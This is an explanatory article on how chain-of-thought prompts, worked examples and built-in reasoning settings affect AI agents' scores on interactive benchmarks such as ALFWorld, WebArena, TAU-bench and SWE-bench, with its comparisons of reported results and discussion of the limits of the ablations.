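# Chain-of-thought prompting and worked examples in tests of AI agents

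## What prompts and worked examples do in an agent test

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers or acts. A worked example, or demonstration, is a completed task that the tester includes in the prompt, the text the model receives as input. Researchers use both when they test AI agents, and whether and how they use them can affect an agent's score.

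An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents more broadly, as any AI that makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, but the loop is what matters for testing. An interactive benchmark is a set of tasks that an agent solves by acting over several steps, for example on a website, in a command line or in a simulated conversation with a customer.

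The prompts, tools and control code around the model make up its scaffold, and any test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffolding as additional software that helps a model perform certain tasks, for example by giving it access to a calculator. Some papers call the scaffold a "harness", but that word can also mean the software that hands out the tasks and grades the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls the first an agent harness and the second an evaluation harness.

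A reasoning prompt, meaning an instruction or format that makes the model write its reasoning first, is only one part of a scaffold. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) divides scaffolds into five components: planning instructions, tool use, memory, chain-of-thought formatting, and a self-evaluation prompt after each step. Each can be on or off, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible scaffolds around the same model. A study that swaps one whole scaffold for another may therefore change all five components at once, so readers can't attribute the result to the reasoning prompt alone. Many current models also reason without a reasoning prompt because their developers trained them to. This built-in reasoning often has an adjustable effort setting.

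Elicitation is the effort to make a trained model perform as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools, picking the best of several responses, using agent scaffolds, and having copies of the model criticise each other's work. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under the prompt and scaffold used and its score under the best ones available. According to the AI Security Institute, research has found gains from elicitation comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, though that range covers elicitation techniques in general, not prompts alone. An ability that the model already had but showed only with a better prompt is called a latent capability. If two models have different elicitation gaps under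 the same prompt, a new prompt can cause a ranking reversal, in which the lower-scoring model overtakes the other.

### The loop in symbols

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, give a compact notation for the loop. The fixed context $c$ contains the general instructions, any demonstrations and the description of the task. The history after $t$ steps is

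$$h_t = (r_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, r_t, a_t, o_t)$$

where $r$ is a thought (a piece of reasoning in words), $a$ is an action and $o$ is an observation, the result that comes back from the environment. At the next step the model samples

$$r_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid c, h_t)$$

The environment executes $a_{t+1}$ and returns $o_{t+1}$. The scaffold adds all three to the history and calls the model again, until the task ends or the agent runs out of steps. The complete history is called the trajectory. Because the model samples its output, two attempts at the same task can produce different trajectories, so careful testers run several.

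A language model writes from left to right, so the thought comes first and the action depends on it:

$$P(r, a \mid c, h_t) = P(r \mid c, h_t)\, P(a \mid c, h_t, r)$$

An actions-only agent runs the same loop with every $r$ deleted. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), whose *ReAct* paper made this loop standard, stress that a thought changes only the text from which the model picks its next action, not the environment.

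A demonstration is part of $c$. It stays the same throughout the task, and the model rereads it at every step. A reasoning prompt adds perhaps one sentence to $c$, but it mainly affects $h_t$, which fills up with thoughts as the task goes on.

### One task under three prompts

ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text simulation of a household, built for training and testing agents. One of its tasks is to put a spray bottle on the toilet. The agent starts in a bathroom with four cabinets, a countertop, a garbage can, two sinks and a toilet, and it isn't told where the bottle is. In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) print a successful run with six actions: go to cabinet 1 (which holds a cloth, a soap bar and a soap bottle), go to cabinet 2 (which is closed), open cabinet 2 (which holds a candle and the spray bottle), take the bottle, go to the toilet, and put the bottle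 down. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) give a four-action solution to the same task. They leave out going to cabinet 1, which is unnecessary if you know where the bottle is, and opening cabinet 2.

Kim and colleagues use this run as a demonstration, but the table treats it as the tested task. It shows what each prompt adds, using their instructions, and what the model might then write when cabinet 2 is open and the bottle is in view.

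| Prompt | Text that the prompt adds | Model's output at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | "You should directly output the action in this turn." | The action: take spraybottle 2 from cabinet 2 |
| Thought before each action | In place of that sentence, an instruction to "first think about the current condition and plan for your future actions" and then act | A thought (the bottle is here, so the next thing is to take it), then the same action |
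| Thought plus one demonstration | The same instruction, and before the task the full record of a different, finished task with its thoughts, actions and observations | A thought and an action, both likely to copy the demonstration's wording |

The demonstration in the last row could be a run that Yao and colleagues print, in which the agent has to put a clean lettuce on a dining table. In eight actions and five thoughts, the agent looks in the fridge, finds the lettuce on the table, washes it in the sink and brings it back. Searching the likely places one by one, opening what is closed, and noting what has been found and what comes next all carry over to the bathroom, but the washing doesn't. Yao and colleagues avoided such mismatches in their own experiments by taking the demonstrations from the same type of task as the test.

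Most real experiments are less tidy than the table. Kim and colleagues included a demonstration in both of their conditions but removed the thoughts from it for the actions-only agent, and Yao and colleagues did much the same. These studies compare demonstrations with and without thoughts, and neither comparison includes an agent that reasons with no example to follow. The removal can also be slightly incomplete. The actions-only lettuce prompt that Yao and colleagues print still contains one of the five thoughts, although its caption says it has none.

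### History

Chain-of-thought prompting and worked examples both come from tests in which a model gives a single answer. In 2020 Brown and colleagues, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, showed that a model could handle a new task after reading a few examples of it in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. It relies on in-context learning, in which material in the prompt changes the model's behaviour but not its weights, the numbers set during training. In 2022 Wei and colleagues wrote out the reasoning inside such examples and named the method chain-of-thought prompting. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues found that a model would also reason without examples if the prompt contained the phrase "Let's think step by step". Later in 2022 Yao and colleagues applied the idea to interactive tasks, using demonstrations that mixed thoughts and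 actions, and reported higher success rates than with actions alone. Wei and Yao both used worked examples to get the model to reason, so the two methods were hard to separate almost from the beginning.

### Why a test with many steps is different

In a question-answering test an error costs one question. In an agent test it can cost the whole task, because later steps build on earlier ones. The simplest model of this assumes that every step must succeed, that each succeeds with the same probability $p$, and that the steps are independent. The chance of finishing a task of $n$ steps is then $p^n$. For 20 steps:

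$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36 \qquad\qquad 0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

A gain of three percentage points per step becomes a gain of about 31 points per task. On a test of single questions the same improvement would be worth three points. The formula can also be turned around to give the task length $H$ at which an agent succeeds with probability $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $s$ at one half, an agent with 95% reliability per step can complete between 13 and 14 steps, and one with 98% can complete about 34. This is one reason to expect a modest change in the prompt could greatly raise or lower an agent's score.

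*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the relation between step accuracy and task length under these strong assumptions, but reports that real models violate them, because accuracy changes over a long task and models sometimes correct their mistakes. When an agent can recover from a mistake, $p^n$ underestimates its chance of success. In the spray bottle task, for example, looking in the wrong cabinet only wastes one action. But when one mistake leads to others, $p^n$ is too high. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites experiments by Sinha and colleagues in which mistakes left in the history caused further mistakes in both small and larger models, although the effect disappeared when the models' built-in reasoning was on. Yao and colleagues print a run in which the failures were clearly not independent. An actions-only agent had to clean a knife. It picked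 up the knife, went to a countertop and tried to use the sink from there. The simulator returned "Nothing happens", and the agent kept going round the same countertops and trying the same failed commands until the record ends.

In an agent test, unlike a single question, a thought from step 2 is still in the context at step 12. If it correctly notes what the agent is holding and what remains to be done, it can prevent the kind of loop the knife agent got stuck in. If it is wrong, the model still reads it at each later step. Kim and colleagues tested how a thought affects the next action. They stopped a run of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in the middle of a task (heat an apple and put it in the garbage can), just after the microwave had opened. They then compared the probabilities of the possible next actions with no thought and with each of three inserted thoughts.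 With no thought, heating the apple was the most likely action, but others kept a noticeable share. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions. The two thoughts with wrong or conflicting information shifted it towards unsuitable ones.

They also measured how spread out these probabilities were over all 134 ALFWorld test tasks, using entropy:

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_a P(a)\,\log P(a)$$

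The average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithm is the natural one, that is roughly the difference between choosing among 3.4 equally likely actions and choosing among 1.35. The apple experiment shows that an agent with lower entropy is more decided but not necessarily more correct.

Demonstrations also teach the agent how to write an action that the environment will accept. ALFWorld expects commands in a fixed form, such as "put spraybottle 2 in/on toilet 1". A model that writes "place the bottle on the toilet" will fail even if it understood the task, and Shridhar and colleagues note that the reply to a failed action contains no useful feedback. Scaffolds can require different formats for the same task. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) gives the spray bottle demonstration in plain text, followed by a rule that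 each response must be either a thought starting with "think" or a single action phrase. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) presents the same run as a series of function calls, in which the agent takes the bottle by calling "take" with one field for the object and another for the place it comes from.

When a demonstration raises a score, part of the gain may come from showing the model the required syntax. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, would treat a required output format as part of the benchmark, and demonstrations and planning routines as part of the scaffold. That rule is sensible for reporting but hard to apply when a demonstration is the model's only source for the format. An experiment can separate the effect of knowing the format from the demonstration's other effects by giving every agent the full list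 of valid commands and only some agents the example.

### The benchmarks

Seven interactive benchmarks come up repeatedly in research on agent prompts.

- ALFWorld: household tasks of six types in a text simulation, usually with 134 test tasks set in rooms that do not occur in the training data.
- WebShop: a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy one that fits a written request, as Yao and colleagues describe it.
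- WebArena: tasks in a web browser, with checks on the page the agent reaches and on the data behind it.
- TAU-bench: customer service for a shop or an airline, in which a second model plays the customer.
- AppWorld: everyday errands such as payments and emails, which the agent carries out by writing code for nine simulated apps with 457 functions between them, by the count of Gupta and colleagues.
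- GAIA: questions for a general assistant that have short, checkable answers but take web searches, file reading and other tools to solve.
- SWE-bench: real issues from Python projects on GitHub, where a fix counts if it passes the project's tests; Anthropic and many others use a checked subset, SWE-bench Verified.

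## Experiments that add a written reasoning step

Researchers measure what written reasoning contributes by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it. This is an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see how much the score changes. An ablation isolates the effect of the reasoning only if everything else stays the same, and in agent tests the examples, the wording of the instructions or the format of the actions often changes too.

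### Early results with demonstrations in the prompt

In the original ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a large Google model from 2022. For each of ALFWorld's six task types, they wrote three solved tasks with thoughts and put two in each prompt. Using every ordered pair gave six prompts per task type. The actions-only agent got the same prompts with the thoughts removed. The thoughts were sparse, and the model determined when to write one.

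With written thoughts, the ReAct agent solved 57% of the 134 test tasks on average, ranging from 48% to 71% depending on the choice and order of the two examples in its prompt. The best result without thoughts was 45%. Thoughts raised the score in all six matched comparisons, by 33% to 90% in relative terms. However, the 23-point range across prompts was almost as large as the 26-point gap between the best result with thoughts and the best without.

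That 26-point gap also depends on how one picks the best prompt. Each of the six task types had its own prompts, so a tester could choose the best one for each type. The simple average of the six best scores is 64% without thoughts and 75% with them, a gap of 11 points. On tasks that involve two objects, the best score was 41% both with and without thoughts.

On WebShop, the prompt held one demonstration and the test had 500 shopping requests. Adding written thoughts raised the share of purchases that met every requirement from 30.1% to 40.0%. The average share of requirements met rose less, from 62.3% to 66.6%, so the thoughts probably turned many near matches into full matches. The gain was much smaller on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, where the score of an agent with a simple search tool rose from 25.7% to 27.4%.

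The first tests on WebArena also put two examples in every prompt. *WebArena* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 succeeded on 8.75% of tasks with chain-of-thought reasoning before each action and 6.41% without it. Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the website doesn't give, and the prompt included a hint to stop if the task seemed impossible. The researchers then removed the hint. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which fit 776 feasible and 36 impossible tasks.

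| Model | Reasoning | Hint | Feasible tasks solved | Impossible tasks recognised | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | Yes | 38 | 14 | 6.41% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | Yes | 50 | 21 | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | No | 38 | 3 | 5.10% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | No | 47 | 3 | 6.16% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | 67 | 28 | 11.70% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | No | 101 | 16 | 14.41% |

With the hint, GPT-3.5 got 19 more tasks right when it reasoned, and 7 of those were impossible tasks that it correctly declined. An agent gets credit for impossible tasks by giving up, so part of the gain may come from giving up more readily. GPT-4 gave up too readily with the hint, wrongly calling 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Without the hint, it solved 34 more feasible tasks but missed 12 more impossible ones. Removing the hint therefore raised GPT-4's overall score, whereas it lowered GPT-3.5's score with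 reasoning. It also changed GPT-4's score by more than reasoning changed GPT-3.5's. There was no GPT-4 run without reasoning, so the effect of reasoning on the stronger model is unknown.

### Reasoning prompts without demonstrations

TAU-bench (2024) compared three agents without giving them demonstrations: one wrote only an action, one wrote a thought and then an action, and one used function calling, a built-in mechanism for issuing structured commands to tools. On the retail tasks, writing thoughts helped the agents that wrote their actions as text. With the strongest models, however, the function-calling agent beat both without being told to write thoughts, so for those models the format of the actions mattered more than the reasoning.

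The airline tasks gave a less clear result. Sierra's *tau-bench*, the public code repository of the company that built the benchmark, lists GPT-4o at 36.5% with actions only and 32.5% with thoughts. There are only 50 airline tasks, so the difference amounts to two of them. The order flips when the agent has to succeed repeatedly. TAU-bench uses a measure called pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ independent attempts at a task succeed. If $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a given task, then, averaging over tasks,

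$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}[p^k]$$

GPT-4o solved a task on both of two attempts 21.7% of the time with actions only and 23.3% with thoughts, and on all of four attempts 14.0% and 16.0% of the time. The agent that wrote thoughts was behind on one attempt, so it could be ahead on two only if its success rate varied more from task to task. The variance of the success rate $p$ across tasks is $\text{pass}^2 - (\text{pass}^1)^2$, or 0.084 with actions only and 0.127 with thoughts. The agent that wrote thoughts solved some tasks fairly reliably and others hardly ever. This is weak evidence because the test is small and many of its tasks may be flawed. Princeton's leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies.

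A newer experiment with more models, *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), turned school maths problems into search tasks. The agent sees only a question, such as how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990, and has to find the prices and discounts in a database of about 32,000 documents. The arithmetic is easy, so most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to look for. Each model got a short prompt with no instruction to reason, a chain-of-thought prompt, or a prompt with an added "thinking" tool that copies the model's preceding text. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the average number of searches per task in brackets.

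| Model | Short prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt | Thinking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 37.4% (5.4) | 46.0% (6.7) | 46.0% (5.2) |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.3% (1.1) | 31.0% (2.9) | 37.8% (1.9) |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.5% (2.1) | 18.3% (2.2) | 19.3% (2.3) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 20.0% (2.1) | 8.7% (1.0) | 22.3% (1.7) |

These are averages over three runs on 100 tasks, so differences of two or three points could be chance. The gains for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B are larger than that. DeepSeek-V3, which has no chain-of-thought result, scored 19.4% with the short prompt and 16.7% with the thinking tool. The thinking-tool score seems to come from only a handful of runs, because it equals one sixth and the model made exactly two searches per task. The study reports no results for its strongest models, o3 and GPT-5, in either reasoning condition.

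The prompts differ in more than the reasoning step. The short one lists little beyond the tools and the answer format. The chain-of-thought prompt also includes advice on searching: start with broad queries, narrow them down, and stop once the answer is clear. That advice could raise an agent's score even without written reasoning. The prompt also contains an instruction to use a "reasoning tool" after each search, but its list of tools doesn't include one.

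This may be what went wrong with Llama-4-Maverick. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, it gave its answer in the required format in only 16% of runs, down from 97%. It also wrote an average of 40 tokens (word fragments) per task instead of 505, although the prompt was meant to produce more reasoning. However, when Zhu and colleagues kept the short prompt but changed the search index or shrank the database, the model followed the format in only 21% to 33% of runs. The same failure can evidently happen without the reasoning prompt, so the drop to 8.7% is poor evidence that reasoning hurts this model.

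### Thinking as a tool call

A "think" tool gives a function-calling agent a place to write thoughts between actions. *The "think" tool* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a version of Anthropic's definition. The tool takes a thought as text and adds it to the log. It fetches no information and changes nothing in the database, so any effect on the score has to come from the writing or from the instructions that accompany the tool.

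The designers of TAU-bench had already tried a "think" function in 2024 and found no gain. They suspected that the function-calling models of the time had no training in that kind of reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic got a different result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the retail tasks, the tool alone raised the single-attempt score from 78.3% to 81.2%. On the airline tasks Anthropic ran four configurations, with these results:

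| Configuration | One attempt | All of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tool nor extended thinking | 33.2% | 10.0% |
| "Think" tool alone | 40.4% | 10.0% |
| Extended thinking (built-in reasoning) alone | 41.2% | 16.0% |
| "Think" tool with a tailored prompt | 58.4% | 34.0% |

The text of the announcement gives slightly different figures for the baseline and the best configuration, 37.0% and 57.0%. With either set of figures, the tool alone accounts for less than half of the gain. In the table, it adds 7 points and the tailored prompt adds another 18. Anthropic reported that the improvements lasted up to five attempts, but on the airline tasks they did so only with the tailored prompt. With the tool alone, the score at five attempts was level with the baseline.

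The tailored prompt included an instruction to list the rules that apply to the customer's request and examples of how to reason through such requests. It therefore combined a reasoning prompt with worked examples, written for this airline's policy. No configuration used the prompt without the tool, so the 18-point gain could come from better thinking, from the reminder to check the rules, or from the examples. Reporting only the jump from 33% to 58% as the effect of "thinking" would credit the tool with all three.

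On SWE-bench, Anthropic compared 30 runs with a similar tool to 144 without it and found a small but statistically significant average improvement of 1.6%. It found no benefit on tasks that need only one tool call or several parallel calls, or on simple instructions with few constraints. Anthropic has since added a note recommending extended thinking over a separate tool in most cases.

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) measures how much such a tool contributes inside a larger scaffold.

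ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses*, removing the scratchpad from the scaffold lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75% and cut the cost by 32%. Even without the scratchpad, the scaffold did much better than a single call with a chain-of-thought prompt, which scored 30%. Most of the improvement over the single call came from dividing the work among specialised roles and checking candidate answers by running code.

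### Models that already reason

Written thoughts seem to matter less once a model has built-in reasoning. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested agents that investigate computer security incidents, with a ReAct prompt and with an actions-only prompt. GPT-4o scored 57.0% with thoughts and 37.15% without, and it also scored 15 to 28 points higher with thoughts on the other three measures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved too. GPT-5 showed no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to the model reasoning before it acts regardless of the prompt.

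Removing the instruction to think no longer ensures that an agent acts without reasoning. With GPT-5, it removes the visible thoughts but leaves the hidden ones. In some models, testers can't turn off hidden reasoning at all. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) set out to compare agents with and without reasoning, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off. The researchers had to use the model's low effort setting, which still produced about 198 tokens of reasoning per step, and they treat the result as a partial ablation. The large gains in older papers come from models that had little or no reasoning of their own, so those gains are a poor guide to what the same prompt would do for a current model.

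### Why a written thought might help

It has been proposed that thoughts help by splitting a goal into subgoals, which Yao and colleagues noticed their actions-only agents often failed to do. In a further ablation, they limited the thoughts to breaking down the goal and naming the current subgoal. The agent could not write that a subgoal was finished, work out the next one, or reason about where an object was likely to be. On ALFWorld, the best scores were 45% with no thoughts, 53% with restricted thoughts and 71% with unrestricted ones. Taken at face value, naming subgoals accounts for 8 of the 26 points, and tracking progress and using common sense account for the rest. But the restricted thoughts were also more frequent, and they lowered the best score on some task types. On tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp, it fell from 72% with no thoughts to 39%.

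Thoughts may also help an agent keep track of the state of its environment. The most direct evidence is a single ALFWorld run in which the agent had written something untrue in a thought and was failing. A person deleted the false sentence and added some hints to a later thought, and the agent then completed the task. This shows that later actions depend on what the thoughts contain, although the hints also gave the agent help it would not normally have. However, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that ReAct agents investigating the cause of a problem often abandoned their stated plans. Some plans became outdated as new evidence came in, agents stopped using some earlier steps as the context grew, and some agents settled on a cause too soon.

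The evidence that thoughts help agents recover from errors is weaker. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed HotpotQA runs by their ReAct agent and classed 47% of the failures as reasoning errors, a category that included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful. The agents in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* also repeated failed tool calls without correcting them. Writing thoughts often fails to break such loops, though these failures can't show that thoughts cause them, because all of the agents wrote thoughts.

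Zhu and colleagues measured how often an agent returns to a topic it searched earlier and then left, which is close to recovery. Models that did this more often were more accurate, and prompts that increased it tended to raise accuracy. With a tool designed to encourage such returns, Qwen3-235B reached 45.7% accuracy, higher than with the thinking tool. Kimi-K2 fits this pattern less well. Its accuracy rose by almost 9 points under the chain-of-thought prompt, while the share of its searches that returned to an old topic hardly changed, from 11.6% to 11.9%.

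The last explanation is that the content of a thought matters less than the computation used to write it. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that writes 100 tokens before acting does more than one that acts at once. The null result for GPT-5 is consistent with this, since that model already does extra computation in its built-in reasoning. The result is equally consistent with the other mechanisms, because built-in reasoning can also contain subgoals and notes on progress. The ARC-AGI-1 ablation can't separate the effect of extra tokens from the benefit of a private scratchpad, as its authors acknowledge.

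Token counts in the GSM-Agent experiment give some reason to doubt that computation alone explains the gains from written reasoning. Kimi-K2 wrote 245 tokens per task with the short prompt, 389 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 792 with the thinking tool, yet it scored 46% in both reasoning conditions. More searching doesn't explain its gain either. When the researchers made Kimi-K2 continue each time it tried to stop, it ran about 25 searches per task and scored only 40%. But Llama-4-Scout scored 25.5% with forced searching, higher than with either form of reasoning. A more precise test is to replace the thoughts with text that has no useful content. Verma and colleagues ran experiments of this sort and concluded that ReAct's gains on ALFWorld came mainly from examples that closely resembled the test tasks.

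### What thoughts cost

An agent that writes thoughts has more chances to break the required format. Llama-4-Maverick is the extreme case, but the thinking tool also reduced the share of correctly formatted answers from 96% to 82% for Qwen3-235B and from 86% to 78% for Llama-4-Scout, though both models became more accurate. Small models may struggle more because they have to learn the reasoning and the action format together from a few examples. When Yao and colleagues tested versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters on HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods, behind even a plain question with no reasoning or search. Training the models on 3,000 successful runs made ReAct the best of the four.

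Thoughts also lengthen the history that the model rereads at each step. If each thought has $m$ tokens and the task takes $n$ steps, the model writes $mn$ tokens of thoughts but rereads

$$m\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

An agent that writes a 100-token thought at each of 20 steps writes 2,000 tokens of thoughts and rereads 19,000, because each thought stays in the context for later steps. Input can account for most of the cost even without thoughts. In the original TAU-bench runs with GPT-4o, it made up about 96% of the agent's cost, mostly because the policy and tool descriptions were long. Storing text that the model has already processed can make rereading cheaper, but it doesn't shorten the context.

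An agent can also reason when it should be looking something up. In the HotpotQA comparison, a model that reasoned without a search tool invented facts or reasoning in 56% of the failures that Yao and colleagues examined. They found no such failures in their sample for the ReAct agent, which could check Wikipedia. Having a tool may not prevent the problem if the agent doesn't use it. GPT-4 had a working browser on WebArena but still wrongly judged more than half of the feasible tasks impossible. Where the number of steps is limited, a thinking tool can also use up steps needed for other actions. The original TAU-bench tests allowed 30 actions per task and counted every tool call as one, so each call to a "think" tool would leave the agent one fewer for finding or changing the customer's booking.

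## Experiments that vary a model's built-in reasoning

A prompt to think step by step may duplicate what a model with built-in reasoning already does, as it seems to have done with GPT-5 in the security-incident test. The tester's main choice is now the model's reasoning setting, which is an on/off switch in some models and, in others, an effort level that changes how many tokens the model uses to reason. According to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has five effort levels, from low to max, and runs at high unless the tester changes it.

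In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested how much asking a model to think step by step still improves its answers. For models without built-in reasoning, the request generally raised average accuracy slightly, but it also made answers more variable and sometimes led to errors on questions the models would otherwise have got right. For reasoning models, the gain was marginal at best, and answers took much more time and many more tokens. The study used question answering, so the models had nothing to look up or try out. Its results therefore don't cover the choice an agent makes at every step between thinking further and acting to see what happens.

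### Effort settings on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on agents. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks, including GAIA, the airline tasks from TAU-bench, and a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. The other six benchmarks covered web tasks (AssistantBench and Online Mind2Web), reproducing the results of published papers (CORE-Bench), scientific programming (SciCode and ScienceAgentBench), and programming-olympiad problems (USACO).

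The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning off and at high effort, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. Each comparison kept the scaffold and tasks the same. According to the scores in the paper's appendix, higher effort lowered accuracy in 17 of 36 comparisons, left it unchanged in 4 and raised it in 15. The abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but that majority, 21 of 36, includes the 4 ties.

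| Model | Comparisons | Rose | Tied | Fell | Range of changes (points) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 | −4.3 to +27.1 | +4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −12.0 to +7.8 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | −22.0 to +6.5 | −2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 to 0 | −0.4 |
| All | 36 | 15 | 4 | 17 | −22.0 to +27.1 | +0.4 |

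The median change is zero. The largest rise was o4-mini's on USACO, from 30.9% to 58.0%, and the largest fall was Opus 4.1's on the airline tasks, from 54% to 32%. A USACO problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the work is mostly finding the algorithm, whereas an airline agent has to look up bookings, apply a policy and change the right records.

All three models tested on the airline tasks at both settings scored lower at high effort, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell from 56% to 44%. But in Anthropic's own test, extended thinking had raised the same model's airline score by 8 points. The two tests used different scaffolds, and their baselines without reasoning differed by more than 20 points. A claim that reasoning helps or hurts this model on TAU-bench is incomplete without the name of the scaffold.

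"High" effort also meant different things for different models. The software that Kapoor and colleagues used sets it to 4,096 reasoning tokens for the Claude models, but OpenAI doesn't publish the equivalent figure for o4-mini. The Claude comparisons measured the effect of turning reasoning on, while o4-mini's baseline already included some reasoning. The better average for o4-mini could come from the model itself, the size of its reasoning budget, or its different baseline.

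### Overthinking

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, looked for the cause of failures in the trajectories themselves. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold and analysed about 3,900 trajectories. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment, and they describe three patterns:

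- Analysis paralysis: the agent makes increasingly elaborate plans but carries out little of them.
- Rogue actions: after an error, the agent issues several dependent actions in one step without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- Premature disengagement: the agent stops because of what it predicts would happen, without testing the prediction.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each trajectory from 0 to 10 for overthinking. The researchers did not tell it whether the agent's fix had worked. Four experts also scored 20 of the trajectories, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

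Models with higher overthinking scores resolved fewer issues. Among reasoning models, each extra point on the score was associated with a drop of about 7.9 percentage points in the share of issues resolved, and the fitted line accounted for 89% of the variation. Among non-reasoning models, the drop was about 15.9 percentage points, and the line accounted for 84% of the variation.

Even a correlation this strong is weak evidence that overthinking causes failure. The correlation is across different models, and a weak model may overthink more and also fail more for other reasons. In the two model families that Cuadron and colleagues tested at several sizes, the smaller versions tended to have higher overthinking scores. Failure may also cause overthinking. The scoring instructions describe a rogue action as coming after a setback, so an agent that is already struggling has more chances to get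 a high score. Premature disengagement also partly overlaps with failure, since an agent that gives up has not finished the task.

In the study's only direct comparison of effort levels, however, OpenAI's o1 resolved more issues at high effort (29.1%) than at low effort (21.0%). Its average overthinking score was also lower at high effort, 2.43 against 2.77, which makes sense if the score measures neglect of feedback rather than the amount of reasoning. Changing the action format had a larger effect than changing the effort level. When o1 at high effort issued its commands through native function calling, it resolved 47.7% of issues and its overthinking score dropped to 1.05.

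The score is still useful for choosing between attempts. When the researchers ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, the success rate rose from 21.0% to 27.3%. Both runs cost $800 in total, compared with $1,400 for one run at high effort. The test used the same model and effort level throughout, so differences between strong and weak models can't explain the gain. But a judge that can tell when an attempt is going badly would produce the same gain even if overthinking were a symptom of failure rather than a cause.

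### Turning reasoning on and off

Studies from 2026 that switch reasoning on and off give mixed results, and the type of task seems to matter. Dai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSearcher*, tested whether models could pick the right tools for a request from a library of about 16,000 programming interfaces. The model searches the library over several turns and then submits a list. The researchers graded the lists with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of submitted tools that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of correct tools that the model submitted:

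$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Turning reasoning on lowered the average F1 of all three Qwen models that they compared.

| Model | F1, off → on | Precision, off → on | Recall, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.443 → 0.392 | 0.430 → 0.408 | 0.492 → 0.400 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.461 → 0.268 | 0.466 → 0.280 | 0.490 → 0.275 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.423 → 0.388 | 0.410 → 0.411 | 0.475 → 0.400 |

Recall fell by more than precision in each case, so the models' main problem was failing to find tools they needed. Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning led the searches away from the functions in the request. They also trained two smaller models to write a reasoning step before each search. Both had a lower F1 than the versions trained without that step, although one produced slightly more lists that were exactly right.

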